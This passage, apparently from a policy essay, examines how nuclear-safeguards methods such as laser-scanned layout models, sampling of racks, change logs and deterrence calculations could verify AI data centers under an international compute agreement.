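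*A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart et al., 2025) describes how inspectors have used laser scanners in Posiva's repository since 2014. After Posiva excavates a section of tunnel, inspectors scan it once with a slow, high-precision scanner on a fixed stand and add the result to a three-dimensional model of the repository. On later visits, they re-verify the section by scanning it with a faster mobile scanner and comparing the measurements with the model.

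The mobile scanner fits in a backpack. In Euronews' *Nuclear inspection* (2018), Vitor Sequeira, who led the project at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), said the main innovation was that the scanner produces a map in real time. The JRC licenses the system for uses outside nuclear safeguards, so an AI inspectorate might be able to license it instead of developing its own.

A moving scanner works out its position from surrounding surfaces, and small errors build up as the inspector walks. Over a long tunnel or aisle, these errors can bend the map slightly, so a wall that has not moved may appear to be in the wrong place. Errors within a single room are much smaller. In a data hall, inspectors could compare one aisle at a time and check anything suspicious with a fixed scanner.

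Posiva could not fix the repository's layout in advance, because the layout depends on the rock found during digging. ESARDA (2018), in the bulletin of a European association for safeguards research, reports that the design and site declarations are therefore to be updated after any major design change. In the same bulletin, Pentti and Okko study how instruments could reveal undeclared digging between visits. Posiva had installed most of these instruments for its own research on the rock and groundwater.

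One network of 18 automatic stations detects small seismic events and locates blasts accurately enough to confirm that they belong to the licensed excavation. In a test, it could also distinguish simultaneous blasting elsewhere. It is less reliable for tunnels bored without explosives, but groundwater sensors can help with those. In 2008 a pilot hole hit a water-bearing zone of rock and leaked for more than two weeks. The water level fell by about 8.5 meters in a borehole 230 meters away and by a meter in one about 900 meters away. However, these sensors can miss digging outside such zones, and they give only a rough location. Temperature responded much more slowly. One borehole took five or six years to show the effect of a tunnel passing 20 to 35 meters away.

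*Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* (Lam Redondo, IAEA, 2023) suggests that seismic and remote monitoring could reduce the number of inspections. In a data hall, sealed power and flow meters could serve a similar purpose by recording what happens between visits. Vibration sensors in the floor might detect someone drilling through concrete, but pumps and fans would add noise, and contractors drill holes for ordinary repairs.

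Onkalo is a good model for the shell of a data hall, because walls and floors change about as rarely as finished tunnels, but racks change far more often. The reference model should therefore have separate layers for the shell and the equipment, so that inspectors can replace the equipment layer without accepting changes to the shell. Like Rokkasho, Onkalo has had a willing host, so it is weaker evidence about cheating. The paper by Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues also comes from the inspectorates and the research center that built the mobile scanner, but it supports the claim that inspectors can keep such a model current for ten years, longer than most AI racks are likely to stay in use.

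### Telling the inspectorate about changes

Once a data hall is running, the operator must tell the inspectorate about any changes. Under the European nuclear rules, operators must declare significant changes to an installation's purpose, type or layout as soon as they decide on them, and at least 20 days before work starts. The rules specifically mention changes that affect the routes to nuclear material. Operators can declare most other changes up to 30 days after the work is complete.

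Twenty days would suit a new wall in a data hall, but the second deadline is too loose. At the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, the example hall would have about 150 unexpected interruptions in 30 days. If repairs went unrecorded for that long, inspectors would find many differences that nobody had declared yet. A same-day log would work better, since technicians already record most repairs. The following rules keep the 20 days and add invented deadlines for the rest:

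| Change | Notice | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| New wall, opening, transformer or outgoing fiber | 20 days before work starts | Visit while the work is still visible |
| New model of rack | 20 days before work starts | New equipment scan and power baseline |
| Identical replacement for a rack, part or cable | Log entry the same day | Random checks |
| Emergency work on power or cooling | Within 24 hours | Visit within a week |

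Some events should trigger a visit even without a notice, such as a broken seal, an unexplained remainder in the energy balance, a request to the electricity company for more capacity, or a satellite image of undeclared digging. Many small changes together should also trigger one. For instance, if the operator has replaced 15 of the 150 racks since the last scan, inspectors could make a new equipment layer even though each replacement was routine.

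If inspectors replace the reference model with the new scan after each visit, an operator could add cables gradually without triggering a warning. For example, an operator could add 200 thin fiber cables to a tray before each visit, too few for the comparison software to flag, and the tray would hold 1,000 extra cables after five visits. Inspectors should keep every old version and compare new scans with the first one as well as the latest. The operator and the inspectorate could both sign each version so that neither could later replace it.

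An operator who knew that inspectors came on the first day of each quarter could fit most of a three-month training run between visits. If they came on random days, four times a year on average, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one visit during the run. Notice before each visit should be short, because racks are heavy and a crew that removed one every hour would need more than a day to clear out 28. But a technician can pull out an undeclared fiber in seconds, which no notice period is short enough to prevent, so inspectors would need seals or cameras at the most important ports.

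### How many racks to check

On a routine visit, inspectors would check only some of the racks. For each one they would compare the model, position, power feeds, coolant hoses and cables with the operator's current records. The chance of finding at least one altered rack is:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of racks in the hall, D is the number the operator has altered, n is the number inspectors check, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every rack in the sample is unaltered.

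Suppose the operator has altered 3 of the 150 racks and inspectors check 50 at random. The first altered rack has a 100 in 150 chance of going unchecked. If it does, the second has a 99 in 149 chance, and if both do, the third has a 98 in 148 chance. Multiplying these gives a 29 percent chance that inspectors miss all three, so they find at least one altered rack 71 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, they have to check 95 racks.

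The IAEA approximates the sample size as n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing everything. With β at 5 percent, this also gives 95 racks here.

Larger violations need much smaller samples:

| Altered racks | Accelerators in them | Racks to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 143 |
| 3 | 216 | 95 |
| 10 | 720 | 38 |
| 28 | 2,016 | 14 |

At 15 minutes per rack, checking 14 racks would take three and a half hours and checking 143 would take 36 hours. Random checks therefore work well for an agreement concerned with thousands of accelerators. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a single rack could exceed the limit, so inspectors might as well check every rack.

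The operator may prefer several short visits to one long one. If inspectors checked a fresh sample of 20 racks on each visit, they would have a 35 percent chance per visit of finding at least one of three altered racks, and a 95 percent chance over seven visits. Seven visits would take 140 checks, compared with 95 in a single long visit, and would work only if the alterations stayed in place throughout.

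The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize an altered rack when they see one. If they noticed only four out of five, checking 95 racks would give them an 88 percent chance of detecting an alteration instead of 95 percent. Durst and colleagues suggested giving nuclear inspectors a headset that would compare what they see with reference images, and estimated that developing and demonstrating it would cost $300,000. The idea might work better in a data hall, where most racks look alike and an unusual one stands out.

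The operator should hand over its change log before anyone picks the racks to inspect, because otherwise it could add entries to explain whatever was in them. Both sides could then roll dice to pick the racks, and staff would stop work on those racks until inspectors had finished.

A sample of declared racks cannot include racks in a hidden room, so inspectors would have to divide their time between the racks and the building's shell. There are few large openings and medium-voltage cables, so inspectors could check all of them on each visit and sample the smaller openings and cables.

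### Repairs that look like cheating

Repairs produce many of the same signs as an alteration. A technician replacing a failed switch may move a cable to a different port, and one in a hurry may leave a panel off or forget to update the log. A laser scan would also pick up an open rack door or a parked trolley. Staff could avoid some of these false alarms by closing rack doors and clearing the aisles before a scan.

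By a rough calculation, the example hall would have about 1,800 unexpected interruptions a year. If half of them led to a change in the equipment or cabling, and technicians forgot to log one change in 50, about 18 changes would be unlogged by the end of the year. Inspectors who checked a third of the racks would find about six of them. If the operator had also altered three racks, inspectors would find one of those on average. They would then have about seven discrepancies to explain, and only the one from the operator's alterations would matter.

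To separate them, inspectors would start with the log. If an entry covers the difference, they check that the change went no further than what was logged. For example, an entry for a new switch would not cover an extra fiber leaving it. If there is no entry, they ask for other evidence of a repair. A real failure usually leaves an alarm in the monitoring software, a work order, and often a broken part that the supplier has to replace. The operator could keep broken parts until the next visit, or record where it sent them. The operator could fake all of this for one cable, but the supplier's records would have to match.

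Anything still unexplained stays open as a discrepancy, with a deadline, and inspectors enlarge the sample around it. They should also look at where the discrepancies are. Four independent mistakes scattered at random among 15 rows would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of all being in the same row. Real mistakes are less independent, because one careless technician may have worked along the whole row. Four unlogged cables in one row would therefore justify tracing them to their far ends, but not accusing anyone.

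An operator could keep poor records to hide a real alteration among the mistakes. The agreement should therefore set a maximum error rate for the log. If inspectors found that more than, say, one change in 50 was unlogged, the operator would have to resurvey the whole hall and pay for a second inspection.

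## What a verified layout proves about AI compute

Suppose inspectors have finished checking the example hall and have an explanation for every discrepancy. To draw a conclusion about AI chips, they would have to reason as follows:

1. The declaration covers everything on the site that could house, power, cool or connect a cluster.
2. The inspectors would have found any concealment large enough to matter.
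3. Nothing relevant has changed since they looked.
4. Therefore, any undeclared cluster large enough to matter is either in the declared racks or at another site.

A verified layout proves something only about the areas the declaration covers. If an agreement lets the operator leave its office building out of the declaration, even a perfect scan of the hall reveals nothing about the offices. At Tuwaitha, Iraq had undeclared buildings near ones that inspectors visited regularly.

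The hardest premise to support is that inspectors would have found a concealment if there were one. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no such simple way to prove that it lacks one. The strength of a clean inspection as evidence therefore depends on how likely inspectors were to find a concealment. Suppose the inspectorate initially puts the chance of a concealed room at 10 percent. If inspectors would find such a room 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If they would find it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 percent. The real detection rate depends on the size of the concealment. A room for 28 racks should show up in both the dimensions and the power balance, but a single rack could escape the power balance, and one extra fiber is even harder to find.

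The conclusion also goes out of date, and the parts about cables do so faster than the parts about concrete. Keeping it current requires seals, sealed meters and repeat visits.

An inspectorate that is 95 percent sure of each of the three premises is guaranteed only 85 percent confidence in the conclusion, because the three 5 percent doubts can add up to 15 percent. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level of confidence that a verifier might accept. To guarantee that level, the inspectorate would have to keep the three doubts to a combined total of 10 percent or less.

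### Where AI proposals place the idea

Baker and colleagues discuss DIV in three sentences and list it among 15 supplementary mechanisms, along with satellite images, financial audits and security cameras. They call a mechanism supplementary if it is too narrow to achieve any of their verification goals or if a cheat could clearly get around it even when inspectors did everything right. Their six main layers of verification are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

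They do not say which reason applies to DIV, but it is certainly too narrow. One of their goals is to establish that a state has no undeclared clusters anywhere, and DIV covers only declared sites. The low ranking therefore seems fair for DIV on its own. DIV matters more as support for two of the main layers, because a cable or power feed missing from the drawings can bypass a network tap or a meter.

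Other proposals describe data center inspections in more detail, but most leave out the building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of what inspectors might check. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* came out of an April 2026 research event that used Uppsala University's data on arms control. In it, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari study 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and recommend continuous monitoring first, with inspections as a second layer.

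| Proposal | What inspectors or monitors would check | Building layout |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Identity and number of chips, tampering, security, power use, and traffic through the gates | Not listed |
| Wasil and colleagues | Chip identifiers and logs, total computing power, security, training records and tampering | Not listed |
| Harack and colleagues | The building, the hardware in it and how the hardware is connected | Included |
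| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Power-grid, chip-export and cloud data, then anomalies on site | Not mentioned |

Harack and colleagues come closest to DIV, though they don't apply the term to data centers. They propose that a state use methods from nuclear arms control to show that its buildings match their design specifications. Inspectors would work intensively at first, then return at random times, when the operator changes the hardware, or when the other side asks for an inspection. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data center is very unlikely to see anything highly sensitive. That may be true, but a full set of power diagrams and network records reveals much more than a walk does.

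Although Wasil and colleagues do not include layout in their data center inspections, they use similar reasoning for chip factories. They suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. They also list concealed hardware as a way to evade a data center inspection. A layout check would make hardware harder to conceal.

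Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors compare a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips, which could reveal a hidden room even if inspectors had no floor plan. They would also have inspectors monitor the gates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a strong precedent for this, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Monitoring a data center's gates could catch undeclared chips on their way in, but not chips that arrived before monitoring began, so an existing hall would still need a search.

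### A hidden site elsewhere

The most damaging objection to verifying layouts is that a cheat can leave the declared halls unchanged and build elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could hide several clusters of this size and train one model across them, so they recommend tracking chips rather than looking for data centers.

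A point by Baker and colleagues strengthens the objection. A sensible cheat chooses the method that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would find 90 percent of concealed rooms at declared sites but only 30 percent of secret sites. The cheat would build a secret site, so the system's real detection rate would be 30 percent. Using better scanners to raise the first figure to 99 percent would not change that rate. If inspectors never checked layouts, however, declared sites might become the weakest part. An inspectorate should therefore improve its layout checks until hiding a cluster at a declared site is no easier than hiding one elsewhere, then spend its money on searching for secret sites.

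The main reply to the concern about secret sites is that they need more people and equipment, because they can't share a declared hall's substation, chilled water or repair crews. Each addition creates another chance of exposure. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with this kind of construction, so the state might have to hire one of them, and someone there might talk.

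If 100 people knew about a secret site and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63 percent. Article X of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to make such reports more likely. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and requires the parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection.

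A government would not pick its staff at random, though. Harack and colleagues expect a determined state to employ only people it trusts and to keep anyone who has seen a violation away from interviewers. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of engineers a secret project needs, although people may still have to build and maintain the data center. The reply is good evidence that layout checks make cheating harder, but it doesn't prove that no secret site exists.

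### Denser chips and unknown workloads

Even at a declared site, an operator can put better chips in the same racks. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a hall with the same walls and power supply could do four times as much computing after three years of upgrades. A verified power supply still limits the number of racks the operator can run, but inspectors need a new inventory after every refit to know how much computing the racks can do.

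Progress in algorithms and chips also shrinks the hidden room that inspectors need to find. Scher and Thiergart cite a second estimate, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. After two years, the work of 28 hidden racks would fit in about three racks with the same chips. With newer chips as well, the work would need only about 160 kW, slightly more than one rack draws in the example hall. Checks that would easily have found the original room could miss one that small.

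Layout checks are a poor way to keep a given AI capability out of reach for many years. Baker and colleagues think that verification of any kind probably can't achieve this. They would instead use verification to oversee the most advanced systems, to give governments time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread. These systems will likely keep needing large clusters, which a layout check has the best chance of finding.

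Confirming that a building matches its declared layout also doesn't show what its chips are computing. A layout check can therefore only support other methods of verifying an agreement that bans certain kinds of training.

A verified layout contributes more directly to an agreement that limits how much computing power each side may own. Verifying such a cap requires each side's declaration of what it owns and a way to look for undeclared clusters. As Baker and colleagues point out, it does not require knowing what the chips are doing. A layout check covers the part of the search for undeclared clusters that takes place at declared sites.

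### Deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden

Each of these checks can fail, which would be a serious problem if the cheat didn't care about getting caught, but Cankaya argues that a party to an AI agreement usually would. A state that wants to keep the benefits of the agreement while breaking it has to stay hidden every time, whereas an openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure. Several imperfect checks may be enough to deter such a state.

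The idea comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied how parties who distrust each other can compute something together from their private data. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, explain that in this model a cheat may do anything, but the honest parties have at least a fixed minimum chance of catching it. Cryptographers call that minimum the deterrence factor. In Cankaya's version for AI agreements, verification deters cheating when

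*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of exposure and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a government expects a concealed room to be worth $10 billion to it, and exposure would cost it $30 billion in sanctions and lost chip imports. To deter the government, the chance of detection must be more than one in three. If the room is hidden so well that measuring the building has only a 20 percent chance of exposing it, the expected cost of exposure is 0.2 × $30 billion = $6 billion, and the government goes ahead. If checking the power balance adds an independent 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one check succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent. The expected cost rises to $10.8 billion, just enough to deter the government.

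This calculation assumes that the government keeps the whole gain even if inspectors catch it. If inspectors found the room before the cluster finished its work, the gain would be smaller and deterrence stronger.

Other assumptions favor the inspectors. The two checks have to fail independently, so measuring the same false wall twice with the same scanner would add much less than using a second method. Cankaya also warns that a state can secretly practice on a replica of the verification system. It could buy a commercial laser scanner and test a false wall against it before building one in the data hall. Nobody has measured a minimum chance of detecting a concealed room in a data hall, whereas cryptographers can often prove a minimum chance of detection from the design of a protocol.

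The government may also expect to gain more from the hidden cluster than it would lose by being caught. If it thought the cluster would give it a military advantage worth $40 billion, and getting caught would cost it $30 billion, even certain detection would not deter it. Cankaya leaves open how much covert computing would be enough to matter, and until someone answers that, nobody can calculate how good the inspections have to be.

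### When a discrepancy could be a mistake

The formula treats detection and exposure as the same event, but an inspector may find a suspicious pipe without being able to show that anyone cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the government in the example could pass off half of all detected violations as mistakes, its chance of exposure would fall from 36 to 18 percent, and the expected cost of cheating would fall to $5.4 billion, low enough for cheating to pay again. Deterring it would then take five independent checks of the same quality instead of two.

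Blaming the operator for every discrepancy would lead to false accusations, which are unfair and also weaken deterrence. Suppose the inspectorate wrongly penalized 10 percent of honest governments. Cheating would then raise a government's risk of punishment only from 10 to 36 percent, and the extra expected cost would be $7.8 billion, less than the gain. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation. He cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

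The two sides should therefore agree in advance on what happens after an ambiguous finding. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. Applied to the supposed drain that carried cold water under pressure, they might look like this:

| Response | Invented example for the pipe |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Operator produces the piping drawing and work order within two days |
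| Focused investigation | Inspectors trace the pipe, measure its flow and rescan the walls around it |
| More intrusive access | Operator opens the wall or lets inspectors drill a small hole |
| Precautionary pause | Operator closes the valve on the pipe, or shuts down the hall if that is not enough |
| Partial penalty | The other parties withhold some benefits until they get an explanation |

Most cases should end near the top of the table. The focused investigation also takes up operators' time, which gives them a reason to keep good records. The IAEA usually responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent for a data hall would be a complete new survey.

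Cankaya wants such a procedure to reliably determine whether a discrepancy is due to technical error or malice, and recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like. An inspectorate could do this in data halls whose operators have no reason to cheat, by recording how often a cable is in the wrong port or a drawing is out of date. It would then have some basis for judging whether four such mistakes in one hall are unusual.

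Layout discrepancies should be easier to resolve than many digital ones. A mismatch between two cryptographic records may come from a brief hardware fault that nobody can reproduce, but a pipe missing from the declared layout is still there the next day, and inspectors can follow it to the other end. Closing its valve might show whether it cools hidden racks, because racks that depended on the water would soon overheat.

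The operator must not be able to use the procedure to stall. Under *Article X*, a majority of the treaty's executive council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials may inspect any vehicle that leaves. Even if a crew emptied the concealed room in time, its undeclared power cables and cooling pipes would still be there, so the room would still not match the declared layout.

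A council vote could still block an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, so they recommend that anomalies in the monitoring data trigger inspections automatically. In a data hall, a broken seal or an unexplained 3.6 MW would be a suitable trigger.

For disputes that remain, Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The commission might also have to decide who was responsible, since a company could build a secret room without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. Reporting the room promptly would be some evidence of a government's good faith, while staying silent would raise suspicion that it was involved. They also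 suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation itself, so an operator could not stall the case forever by refusing to open the wall.
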